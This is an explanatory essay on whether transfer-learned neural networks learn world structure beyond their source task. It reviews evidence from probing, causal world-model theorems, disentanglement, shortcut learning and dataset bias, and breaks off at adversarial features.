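# Do transfer-learned networks learn deeper world structure than their task requires? The evidence, and the arguments against calling it understanding

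## What transfer learning is, and what it would mean to learn more than a task requires

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and reusing what it learned on another. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training it means feeding it examples and gradually adjusting the weights until its answers are right. This takes many examples, which aren't available for many useful tasks. So engineers first train the network on a *source task* that has abundant examples, a stage called *pretraining*, and then move it to the *target task* they care about.

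Pretrained networks often do well on tasks they did not encounter in training. Researchers agree on this but disagree about what it implies. Some infer that such a network has learned features of the world, and some also infer that it understands part of the world. The second inference does not follow from the first, because a network might have an accurate internal representation of something and still understand nothing. Good transfer might not even establish that the network has such a representation.

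The standard example uses networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) transferred such networks to chest X-rays, clip art and quick line drawings, and compared them with networks of the same design that started on the target task from random weights. In *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) applied an ImageNet network to eleven collections, one of which held only 438 pictures of knots in spruce wood, far too few to train the network's 138 million weights from scratch. In language, the usual example is BERT, which Google pretrained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Engineers then reuse it for tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

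A network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The pattern of activations that an input produces is called a *representation*. The term is technical, and whether the pattern represents anything in the philosophical sense is a separate question. There are two main ways to reuse a pretrained network, and they support different conclusions. With *frozen features*, an engineer leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains only a small readout that maps the activations to the target answers. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), for instance, a vision network of about 7 billion weights stayed fixed while a readout of about 2.1 million learned to classify X-rays. With *fine-tuning*, training continues on the target task and changes the pretrained weights.

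If a network does well with its features frozen, its activations already contained what the target task needed, in a form the readout could use. Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned what it needed from the target task. The gap between frozen and fine-tuned performance can be small. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, reports strong results across many vision tasks with the network frozen. The gap can also be large. In the simulated robot tasks of *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing a pretrained image encoder cut the success rate from 97.0% to 77.2%, no better than the 78.1% of an encoder that started with random weights and trained only on the robot tasks. Frozen performance also doesn't predict fine-tuned performance very well. *Cryo-Bench* (2026), which compared pretrained encoders on maps of ice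 and snow, found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between the two, too weak to distinguish from chance, and one encoder fell from third place to fifteenth.

### Reading activations and changing them

Transfer scores are indirect evidence about what a network contains. A more direct method is the *probe*, a small model trained to read a property from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text. Nobody trained it to recognise nouns and verbs, but a researcher can record its activations for each word, label them with the correct parts of speech, and train a probe to predict those labels. The simplest probe is linear. It computes Wh + b from the activation vector h, where the matrix W and offset b are learned, and turns the result into a probability for each label.

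A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Researchers test whether a network uses a property by *intervention*, which means changing an internal activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. One method is to delete the information a probe reads. If a linear probe reads a yes-or-no property along the direction w, replacing the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w removes what that probe was reading. If the network's answers then get worse, the network was probably using the property, though the deletion may have damaged neighbouring information too. If the answers stay the same, the network may still use the property, since it may hold a second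 copy elsewhere. Another method is to run the network on an input that has the property, copy the relevant component of the activations into a run on an input that lacks it, and check whether the output shifts accordingly.

The results have been mixed. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted grammatical properties that probes could read with high accuracy, and found that word prediction did not always get much worse.

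### What a task requires

To say that a network learned more than its task required, we first need to define what the task required. Let f(x) be the right answer to input x, and group inputs together exactly when f gives them the same answer. This is the coarsest grouping that still determines the right answer, because merging any two groups would combine inputs with different answers. A network that can tell these groups apart can solve the task perfectly, even if it can't distinguish between inputs within a group.

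Inputs can also be grouped more finely by *state*, meaning the facts about the world behind the input. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines this grouping with a set of possible states and a function φ that assigns each input x its state φ(x). A task fits that description of the world when its answers depend only on the state, so that f(x) = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Inputs in the same state then always share an answer, but inputs in different states can share one too. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the position on the board. Two different positions can allow the same legal next moves, so a network that only has to name a legal move can treat them as the same.

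*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives a probabilistic counterpart to the definition. It uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. A representation z of input x is *sufficient* for answer y when I(z; y) = I(x; y), meaning that z keeps all the information x has about y. It is *minimal* when it holds the least information about x of any sufficient representation. A *nuisance* is anything that affects the input but carries no information about the answer. Lighting is usually a nuisance if the task is to name an animal.

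As a toy example, suppose that a set of pictures varies independently in shape (triangle or square), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). There are eight equally likely states, so identifying one takes 3 bits. The source task is to name the shape, which takes 1 bit because it only requires telling apart two groups of four states.

Two networks trained on this source task can learn different activations. Network A's activations differ only between triangles and squares. Network B has different activations for each of the eight states, so it keeps 2 bits that the source task doesn't need. Both score 100% on the source task, so no test on that task can distinguish them. If we then freeze both networks and train a readout for colour, the readout can reach 100% on B. On A it scores 50%, because it receives identical activations for a red triangle and a blue one and can only guess.

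It matters that shape and colour vary independently. If nine triangles in ten were red and nine squares in ten blue, a readout on A could answer "red" for every triangle and "blue" for every square and score 90% on colour, though A keeps nothing about a picture except its shape. Such a correlation can also cause errors on the source task. If every triangle in the training set were red and every square blue, a network could name shapes by colour and get full marks in training, but it would get a blue triangle wrong. A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where conditions change is a *shortcut*. Target scores also need a baseline. If the target task is to say whether a picture shows a large red triangle, a readout that always answers "no" is right 87.5% of the time, even without a network underneath.

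### Why keeping information is not yet learning

Network B's 2 extra bits, about colour and size, don't show that it learned about either. The pixels of the pictures held all 3 bits before any network processed them, and a program that copied its input unchanged would have the same 2 extra bits as B without having learned anything. Achille and Soatto use a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, which states that if a network computes z from x alone, then z cannot contain more information about any y than x did. Each layer of a network can therefore at best preserve the information in its input.

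That way of counting is unsuitable, at least for this purpose, because it ignores the computation needed to use the information. By the standard measure, an intercepted message in a cipher that unlimited computation would break contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but nobody without that computation can get at it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve in predicting Y with no input, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest that any member can achieve when given X. The usable information in X about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). This equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, but when V contains only simple functions, computation on X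 can raise it, as decryption does.

In the toy case, a network can contain information about colour that a linear probe cannot use. Suppose it stores colour in two activations, each independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the picture is red exactly when they differ. Together, the activations contain the full bit of information about whether the picture is red. But a linear probe trained on log loss can do no better than assign probability one half to red for every picture, so the linearly usable information is zero. Another layer that computed whether the activations differ would raise it to one bit. Similarly, BERT's representations contain exactly the same information as the original sentence, as *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes, but they are much more useful to the models that work from them.

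So the sensible test is whether training has made a property easier to read out than it is from raw pixels or from an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. The probe must stay simple, because a powerful enough probe will recover any property computable from the input, and its accuracy then reflects what the probe can compute. *Excess Separability* (2026) takes this as a reason to ignore probe accuracies reported without a baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random representations and a control task in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. An untrained network is also a useful baseline for transfer scores. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which compares frozen image encoders on questions about pictures, includes a randomly initialised encoder to measure how well the trainable part performs without a trained encoder.

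A probe can read more from an untrained network than one might expect. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built something close to the toy case. Their pictures varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and they trained networks to name one of the three. Before training, a linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. With a second set of pictures, large letters made up of small letters, it identified either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training made the feature the network had to name easier to read, unless the probe could already read it perfectly. The other features became harder to read but stayed above chance. A researcher who probed only the network trained to name shape would find texture in it and might report that it had learned about texture. But texture was easier to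 read before training, so training seems to have partly removed information that was already there.

### Three things that "more than the task requires" can mean

The toy case illustrates learning more than a task requires in the sense of *surplus information*, which is information about the state that a network keeps but doesn't need to solve its source task. The amount of possible surplus depends on the source task. Naming one of two shapes requires very little information about the state, so nearly all of it could be surplus. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text presumably leaves much less room for surplus, because the right answer is a set of probabilities for the possible next words, and many facts about the context change some of them.

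*Unlabelled intermediate structure* is a separate case, in which a network learns features that help it reach its answer but that no label names. A network trained to name scenes may develop units that detect beds, though its labels include "bedroom" and not "bed". Those units go beyond the labels but hardly beyond the task, since finding the bed is a good way to recognise the bedroom. How the task groups inputs doesn't settle such cases, because it determines only which inputs the network must tell apart at the end, not what it must compute on the way. A network might detect corners to tell triangles from squares, then discard that information by its last layer, where a probe would find no surplus.

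Data also have *generating structure*, the causes or laws that produce them, such as the gravity behind a record of planetary positions. In the toy case, the pictures come from three independent choices. Network B could hold its 3 bits as three separate switches, one per choice, or as eight unrelated codes, one per state. The surplus is 2 bits either way, but the two forms differ when the network has to learn something new from few examples. Suppose the colour readout is trained on labels for triangles only. With separate switches, what it learns about the colour switch carries over to squares. With eight unrelated codes, it learns nothing about the four that stand for squares, so it has to guess their colours. A learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*, and Vafa and colleagues propose to test for a world model by measuring this bias.

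### From transfer to understanding

People who argue from transfer to understanding pass through several claims on the way, often without stopping at each. Set out in order, they are:

1. The pretrained network does well on a target task. This is an observation, and the only claim on the list that a score can establish alone.
2. It does well because pretraining gave it features that it can reuse. The alternatives are that pretraining merely left the weights in a condition from which further training goes faster, or that the readout did most of the work.
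3. The reused features are features of the world. They might instead be regularities of the data that source and target happen to share, in which case a shortcut would transfer as smoothly as anything else.
4. The network has a *world model*, an internal organisation that tracks the state and how it changes, and draws on it to produce its answers. A collection of separate predictive rules could match it on familiar inputs, and a probe cannot tell whether the network uses what the probe finds.
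5. The network understands that part of the world. Here measurement needs help from philosophy, because two people can accept every experimental result about a network and still disagree about what understanding would take.

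## The case that features which transfer reflect the world

The claim that reused features are features of the world rests on an argument from coincidence. Its central idea comes from Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*. They assume that a limited number of underlying factors, such as the kind of object in view, its position and the lighting, combine to produce the data, and that different tasks depend on overlapping subsets of these factors. A network that has separated out the factors for one task has therefore already separated out some of those needed for another. As support, they cite two transfer-learning competitions from 2011, both won by algorithms that learned their features from data.

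In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining fixed the features before the network met the target task, so the network can't have fitted them to it.
2. The source and target tasks have no labels in common. They do have causes in common, because the same kinds of objects, surfaces and light produced both sets of pictures.
3. A simple readout on the frozen features learns the target task from few examples.
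4. If the features had nothing to do with the shared causes, this success would be a coincidence.
5. So the features probably track the causes.

Simple arithmetic shows why learning from few examples matters. Suppose that pictures vary in 20 independent yes-or-no factors, which gives about a million possible states, and that the target label is one of the factors. If the network represents each factor with its own on-off unit, the readout only has to find the right unit. There are 19 wrong units, and each can be read two ways, with "on" meaning either yes or no. Each of these 38 readings has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten random labels, so the chance that any of them still fits after ten labelled pictures is below 4%. If the network instead gives every state an unrelated code, ten labelled pictures reveal the label of at most ten of the million or so states. Poldrack (2020) argues more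 generally in *The physics of representation* that a system without biases matching the structure of the world would face too many possible inputs to learn from.

Step 1 holds for frozen features but not for fine-tuning, and it weakens if an engineer tries dozens of pretrained networks on the target and reports the best. Step 4 is the main problem, because features that don't track causes can transfer for reasons other than coincidence. If the photographers of both image sets share some habit, for example, a shortcut based on it could also transfer from few examples. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that success requires tracking the causes, and two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind offer one.

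### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It also predicts what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable, which a table of correlations does not. An agent here is anything that makes a decision to score well on some measure, called its utility. A classifier counts, because its decision is a label. The agent's *regret*, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

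The changes are *distributional shifts*, meaning changes in how often different situations occur. Richens and Everitt use shifts that alter a variable regardless of the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of such shifts. The agent knows which shift has occurred but doesn't retrain. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, and that no single policy is best in every environment. If one were, an agent could do well without knowing anything about its environment.

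The proof gradually varies a shift to find the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent forecasts "rain" or "dry" and scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. A researcher who can control the weather wants to find p, the probability of rain when the air pressure is low, and mixes two interventions. With probability q, the researcher forces the pressure low and lets the weather follow. With probability 1 − q, the researcher forces the day to be dry. The chance of rain is then qp. The agent is told q and observes nothing else.

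At q = 0 the agent should forecast "dry", and at q = 1 it should forecast "rain" if p is above one half. An optimal agent switches forecasts at qp = 1/2, where the two are equally good. If the researcher raises q in small steps and the agent switches at q = 0.625, the researcher can infer from the agent's choices alone that p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

Next the researcher forces the pressure high. Suppose the agent now forecasts "dry" at q = 1, so the researcher mixes in days of forced rain instead. The chance of rain is 1 − q + qp′, where p′ is the probability of rain at high pressure. If the agent switches its forecast at q = 0.625, then p′ = 0.2. Forcing the pressure high instead of low cuts the chance of rain from 0.8 to 0.2, so pressure is a cause of rain. If the researcher had forced a barometer's needle instead, the two probabilities would have been equal, even though the needle and rain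 are correlated in ordinary data. An agent that had learned only the correlation would forecast rain whenever someone pushed the needle down, and its regret would be high.

The general proof repeats this step along chains of causes, starting with those closest to the utility. For an optimal agent, it recovers the whole graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility. It works in almost all environments, except finely balanced ones such as those where a variable changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average.

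An imperfect agent's switching point gives only an approximate value of p. The better forecast beats the worse one by |2qp − 1|, so an agent with regret of at most 0.1 may choose either while that gap is below 0.1. With p = 0.8, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, and the researcher would infer a p between 0.73 and 0.89. If its regret is at most 0.01, the inferred range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.81. Similarly, in the theorem, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the weakest causal links may not be recovered. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies under such shifts.

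### Agents with longer goals

The forecaster in this example has no effect on the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act on their environment and have to reach new goals in it. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always sees the current state. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another stays the same over time, and they call the table of these probabilities a world model. A goal is either a sequence of n subgoals, where n is the goal's *depth*, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is a failure rate.

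The proof again looks for a switch. The researcher gives the agent an either-or goal. It must try an action n times in a certain state and get a certain result either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. If P is 0.3 and n is 100, a good agent bets on "more than r" when r is 10 and on "at most r" when r is 50, and it changes over near 30. The switching point therefore reveals P, and more trials reveal it more finely. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

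√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error bound is 0.10 at depth 51. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the optimal one, it is 0.14 at the same depth but 0.014 at depth 5,001. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to model such events well.

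The result does not hold at depth 1, where an agent is optimal only for immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent. It has to identify the action most likely to work, but it does not have to estimate how likely that action is to work. The good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that a good controller must model what it controls, has the same gap, because it permits a "model" that takes the same action in every state.

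Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for better agents.

Two papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random among actions, provided δ is below one half. Such agents must therefore still learn about their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, which is closer to what an experimenter can measure. But part of Nayebi's error bound is never smaller than the average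 regret, however deep the goals are.

Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state, as a network looking at a photograph normally does. Different hidden workings can then lead to identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so low regret no longer determines the true probabilities. Low regret still requires the agent's memory to separate histories that predict clearly different results on the tests. But Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

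That remark affects how the theorems bear on surplus information. They show that sufficiently varied tasks together require a model of the world, not that a network learns more than its tasks require. If pretraining was that varied, its tasks already required the model. The theorems don't establish what a network learns from narrow pretraining.

### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Neither paper shows that any widely used network meets its regret condition, and both demonstrate their methods on small artificial environments. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every mixture of the permitted shifts, on every variable that matters, including ones the agent can't observe. A typical transfer study tests a handful of target tasks. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, which seems plausible, but they don't prove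 how much.

The 2024 theorem varies the environment and keeps the utility fixed, while the 2025 theorem varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed, so neither matches a move from ImageNet to chest X-rays, which changes both. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose an environment's state consists of temperature and pressure. An agent that knows how the pair changes from one moment to the next can plan for any goal without knowing which of the two affects the other within a moment. It needs to know that if someone intervenes to set one of them. By this reasoning, success with new labels on familiar kinds of pictures is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success when conditions change.

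Richens and Everitt intend their theorem to cover classifiers, and formally it does, because a label doesn't alter the thing it describes. But the forecaster in the example knew q, and an ordinary classifier has no input that describes the shift. A forecaster that gave the same answer at every q would be badly wrong at one end of the range. The theorem assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, so a classifier must either infer the shift from its ordinary input or be retrained on data from the new environment.

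Retraining weakens the conclusion. Richens and Everitt's theorem, applied to transfer learning, implies that the source and target data together determine the causal model. As with fine-tuning, the target data may have supplied what the pretrained network lacked. Richens and Everitt also use the theorem to show a limit on transfer. Suppose a disease causes symptoms and a network learns to diagnose it from source data alone. Correlations in those data can't in general reveal which causes which, so without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all shifts in the disease and its symptoms.

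It is also unclear whether a model that a researcher can extract from an agent's behaviour is represented inside the agent. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but explicitly make no claim that the agent uses it to plan, or about what the agent knows. A network's activations determine its policy, so the information must be somewhere in the network. But the researcher extracts it by giving the agent many goals and combining the answers, whereas a readout on frozen features uses the activations for one input at a time. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the first procedure could find information that isn't usable by the second.

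*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the phrase "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that loose sense, the theorems show that any agent that meets their conditions has a world model. To show that a network has one in the stricter sense, meaning that it uses the model to produce its answers, a researcher still has to look inside the network and intervene. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circularity, because assuming that an agent responds correctly to such interventions is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. They seem right about the assumption, but an experimenter can test whether the agent responds correctly instead of assuming it.

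### What unlabelled data leave open

Bengio and colleagues hoped that networks would learn to separate the factors hidden in raw data. A representation that does this is *disentangled*, meaning that a change in one underlying factor changes just one part of it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that networks can't learn such representations from unlabelled data alone.

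The pictures of red and blue triangles and squares show the problem. Suppose we define a new factor, "match", which is on for red triangles and blue squares and off for the rest. If shape and colour vary independently with equal chances, so do shape and match, and shape and match together determine colour. A network that stores shape and match therefore describes the pictures exactly as well as one that stores shape and colour, and unlabelled pictures, however many there are, give no reason to prefer either.

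But the choice matters for transfer. A colour readout trained only on triangles also works on squares if the network stores shape and colour. If the network stores shape and match instead, the readout learns to treat "match" as red and gets every square wrong.

Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent, continuous factors can be recoded in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the data look exactly the same. A method that uses only the data therefore can't identify which coding corresponds to the real causes. It needs an inductive bias that favours one coding, and that bias has to suit the data.

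They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of mostly artificial images, using six methods meant to disentangle factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

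One test by Locatello and colleagues bears directly on the argument from few examples. For each model, they divided a readout's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. If separated factors make learning faster, models with better disentanglement scores should have had higher ratios, but they didn't reliably do so. This counts somewhat against the view that separated factors are what makes transfer efficient, but the evidence isn't strong because, as they acknowledge, few of their models had separated the factors well.

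None of this contradicts Richens and Everitt, whose agents face interventions and not just a fixed dataset. But it does mean that a network can fit its source data perfectly without finding the causes, so something besides fit has to favour them. Source labels and assumptions about how the data arose can both help. An *identifiability* result is a proof that certain assumptions are enough to recover the factors. Comon's classic 1994 result applies when the data are a linear mixture of independent factors whose distributions are not bell curves. For nonlinear mixtures, Locatello and colleagues suggest using groups of related examples, interaction with the environment, or order in time. Hyvärinen and Morioka published identifiability results using order in time in 2016.

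Related examples help in the toy case. Suppose the network is trained on pairs of pictures, on the assumption that exactly one factor differs within each pair. If the shape changes and the colour stays the same, "match" changes too. Two parts of the shape-and-match coding then change at once, which rules that coding out.

A shift in the data can also rule out the wrong factors. Suppose a second set of pictures is 90% red and 80% triangles, with shape and colour still independent. In this set "match" is on for 90% of triangles and only 10% of squares, so shape and match are no longer independent, and a learner that must find factors independent in both sets has to reject that pair. But this works only if the real factors are independent in every set, and in ordinary photographs they often aren't. A collection with more polar bears will also have more snow, mostly in the pictures with the bears.

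## The case that features which transfer reflect the data

Defenders of the rival view accept most of the argument from coincidence, including that reused features probably track causes that the source and target data share. But a dataset also has causes other than objects, surfaces and light. Someone chose what to photograph and how to frame it, a camera and a website processed the file, and engineers collected and labelled it by some procedure. If source and target data share these causes, features that track them can transfer too.

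Such overlap is common. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the image collections LAION and DataComp both draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and that their makers filtered them in similar ways. Another collection, YFCC, comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr and is weighted towards the United States, with some users supplying far more of it than others, according to *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017). A feature that tracked those users' habits could also help with other pictures from Flickr.

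### Shortcuts that transfer

Shortcuts can also come from the scene itself. Suppose that nine in ten photographs of polar bears show snow, and one in ten photographs of brown bears do. A network that detects only snow will classify the bears correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the target task is to tell arctic foxes from red foxes, and snow is distributed in the same way. A readout trained on this network with a handful of labels can also reach 90%. You could not tell from either score that the network has no feature for bears or foxes. On photographs from a zoo where snow is equally common for both species, the readout would score 50%.

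Geirhos and colleagues examined such failures across several fields of deep learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises the general finding that networks tend to learn easy features instead of features of the object when the easy ones are enough for correct answers. A network may then label the same object differently in different surroundings. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards correct answers, whichever features produce them. These errors don't show that the object is missing from the activations, since a network that relies on backgrounds may still encode it.

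### Texture and shape

The best-known claim of this sort concerns texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. People tended to name the shape, while convolutional networks (which scan a picture with small filters) tended to name the texture if they had been trained on ImageNet. Many researchers concluded that these networks were inherently biased towards texture, but in 2020 Hermann, Chen and Kornblith attributed the bias mainly to training objectives and the way engineers alter training pictures.

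Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the 2019 pictures did not compare shape and texture fairly. The chair's "texture" still included its colours and parts of its outline, and it covered both the object and the background. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

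Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while mostly preserving edges, and they weakened shape by cutting each picture into tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts.

The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. People kept 98% with weakened texture and 76% after the shuffle. With a more modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% after the shuffle.

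Shuffling leaves the texture within each tile intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have classified the shuffled images more accurately. That counts against a strong texture bias, but the test is limited because smoothing reduces texture without removing it, shuffling adds artificial edges, and a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs with high confidence. For now, the claim that networks have an inherent texture bias is in doubt, and training clearly affects which cues they rely on.

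The training data also affect which features a network relies on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images, it depended most on local shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images, and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. This fits the view that features reflect the data, since the network relied on whatever predicted the labels. But the colour of a tissue sample and the texture of a field are also features of the world, so relying on them doesn't show that a network has learned only about its dataset.

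### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, looked directly for features of the data by training a classifier to say which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It did clearly better than chance, which it could not have done if all twelve had been fair samples of the visual world. They also found that a model trained to recognise objects in one dataset often did poorly on another. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, responded with a model that has one set of weights for each dataset's bias and another for the visual world that all the datasets share. Their design assumes that what a model learns reflects partly its dataset and partly the world.

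Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections: YFCC, DataComp and CC, which has 12 million captioned web images. They trained one network on a million images from each collection. It named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise these sets when they were small, but scored about 33% on new images.

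They then tested whether features learned only for naming datasets could help to recognise objects. They froze the networks and trained a linear readout to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories:

| What the frozen network had learned to do | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 6.7% |
| Tell three datasets apart | 27.7% |
| Tell six datasets apart | 34.8% |
| Fill in hidden parts of pictures (MAE) | 68.0% |
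| Match altered copies of the same picture (MoCo v3) | 76.7% |

Both sides can claim this result. On the rival view, it shows that transfer to object recognition is poor evidence that pretraining was about objects, since the source labels named only the collection each image came from, yet the features were four to five times as accurate as random ones. Defenders of world features can reply that the network may have learned features of the world from labels about the data. If one collection has more outdoor scenes and another more product pictures, a network trained to name collections may learn to detect trees and products, just as one trained to name bedrooms may learn to detect beds.

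The better reading depends on what the network used to tell the collections apart. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) found that the collections differ in content. For instance, YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics. A classifier could name a picture's collection 82.0% of the time from the full picture, 73.2% from only the outlines of its objects, and 63.8% from a one-sentence caption.

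Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the original size of the pictures matters more. Engineers resize all pictures to the same dimensions before training, but resizing a small picture leaves different traces from resizing a large one. To test whether networks use these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which collection each picture came from, then gave them 1,000 computer-generated patterns with no recognisable content. When the patterns were 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

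Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the real pictures into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels. Because the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, they concluded that most of the apparent difference in content disappears. This conclusion seems too strong, since sorting into three groups finds the largest divisions among the pictures, which needn't follow the collections. If outdoor scenes made up 60% of one collection and 30% of another, a classifier could use the difference even though both contained plenty of outdoor and other scenes. Captions also carry no resizing traces, so the result of Zeng and colleagues still stands.

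The evidence therefore suggests that networks can tell the collections apart by content or by processing traces, and probably use both. The transfer to ImageNet seems more likely to come from content, because a picture's original size can hardly identify one of 1,000 categories. Researchers could test this directly by training a network to sort the computer-generated patterns by size, then trying its frozen features on ImageNet. The result would show how much of the gain over random weights is possible without content.

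### Traces in ordinary pretrained networks

A network can pick up information about which dataset an image came from without being trained on dataset labels. Liu and He trained a linear readout on the frozen features of an MAE network that had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The readout identified whether images came from YFCC, CC or DataComp with 76.2% accuracy.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 frozen image networks. A linear classifier could use the activations of some of these networks to identify the level of file compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. The traces were strongest in networks trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. When the researchers hid 95% of each picture to remove its content, a classifier could still identify the make of camera more than 20%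 of the time from every network of this type. Guessing among the nine makes would be right 11% of the time.

These traces are harmless when they are unrelated to the target label. But if one hospital supplies most of the X-rays of sick patients and another supplies most of the healthy ones, a readout could do well by identifying the hospital. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) investigates a related problem. It tests whether a network can tell which of three collections a scan came from, to help explain why adding outside mammograms had made results worse. All the scans went through the same preprocessing, but that may not remove the signatures because, as the work on resizing shows, the same procedure can leave different traces on files that started out different.

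### Predictive features that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the more radical claim that some of the features networks rely on are invisible to people. Their evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network give the wrong answer. They argue that these changes often alter features that really predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as quirks of the network.

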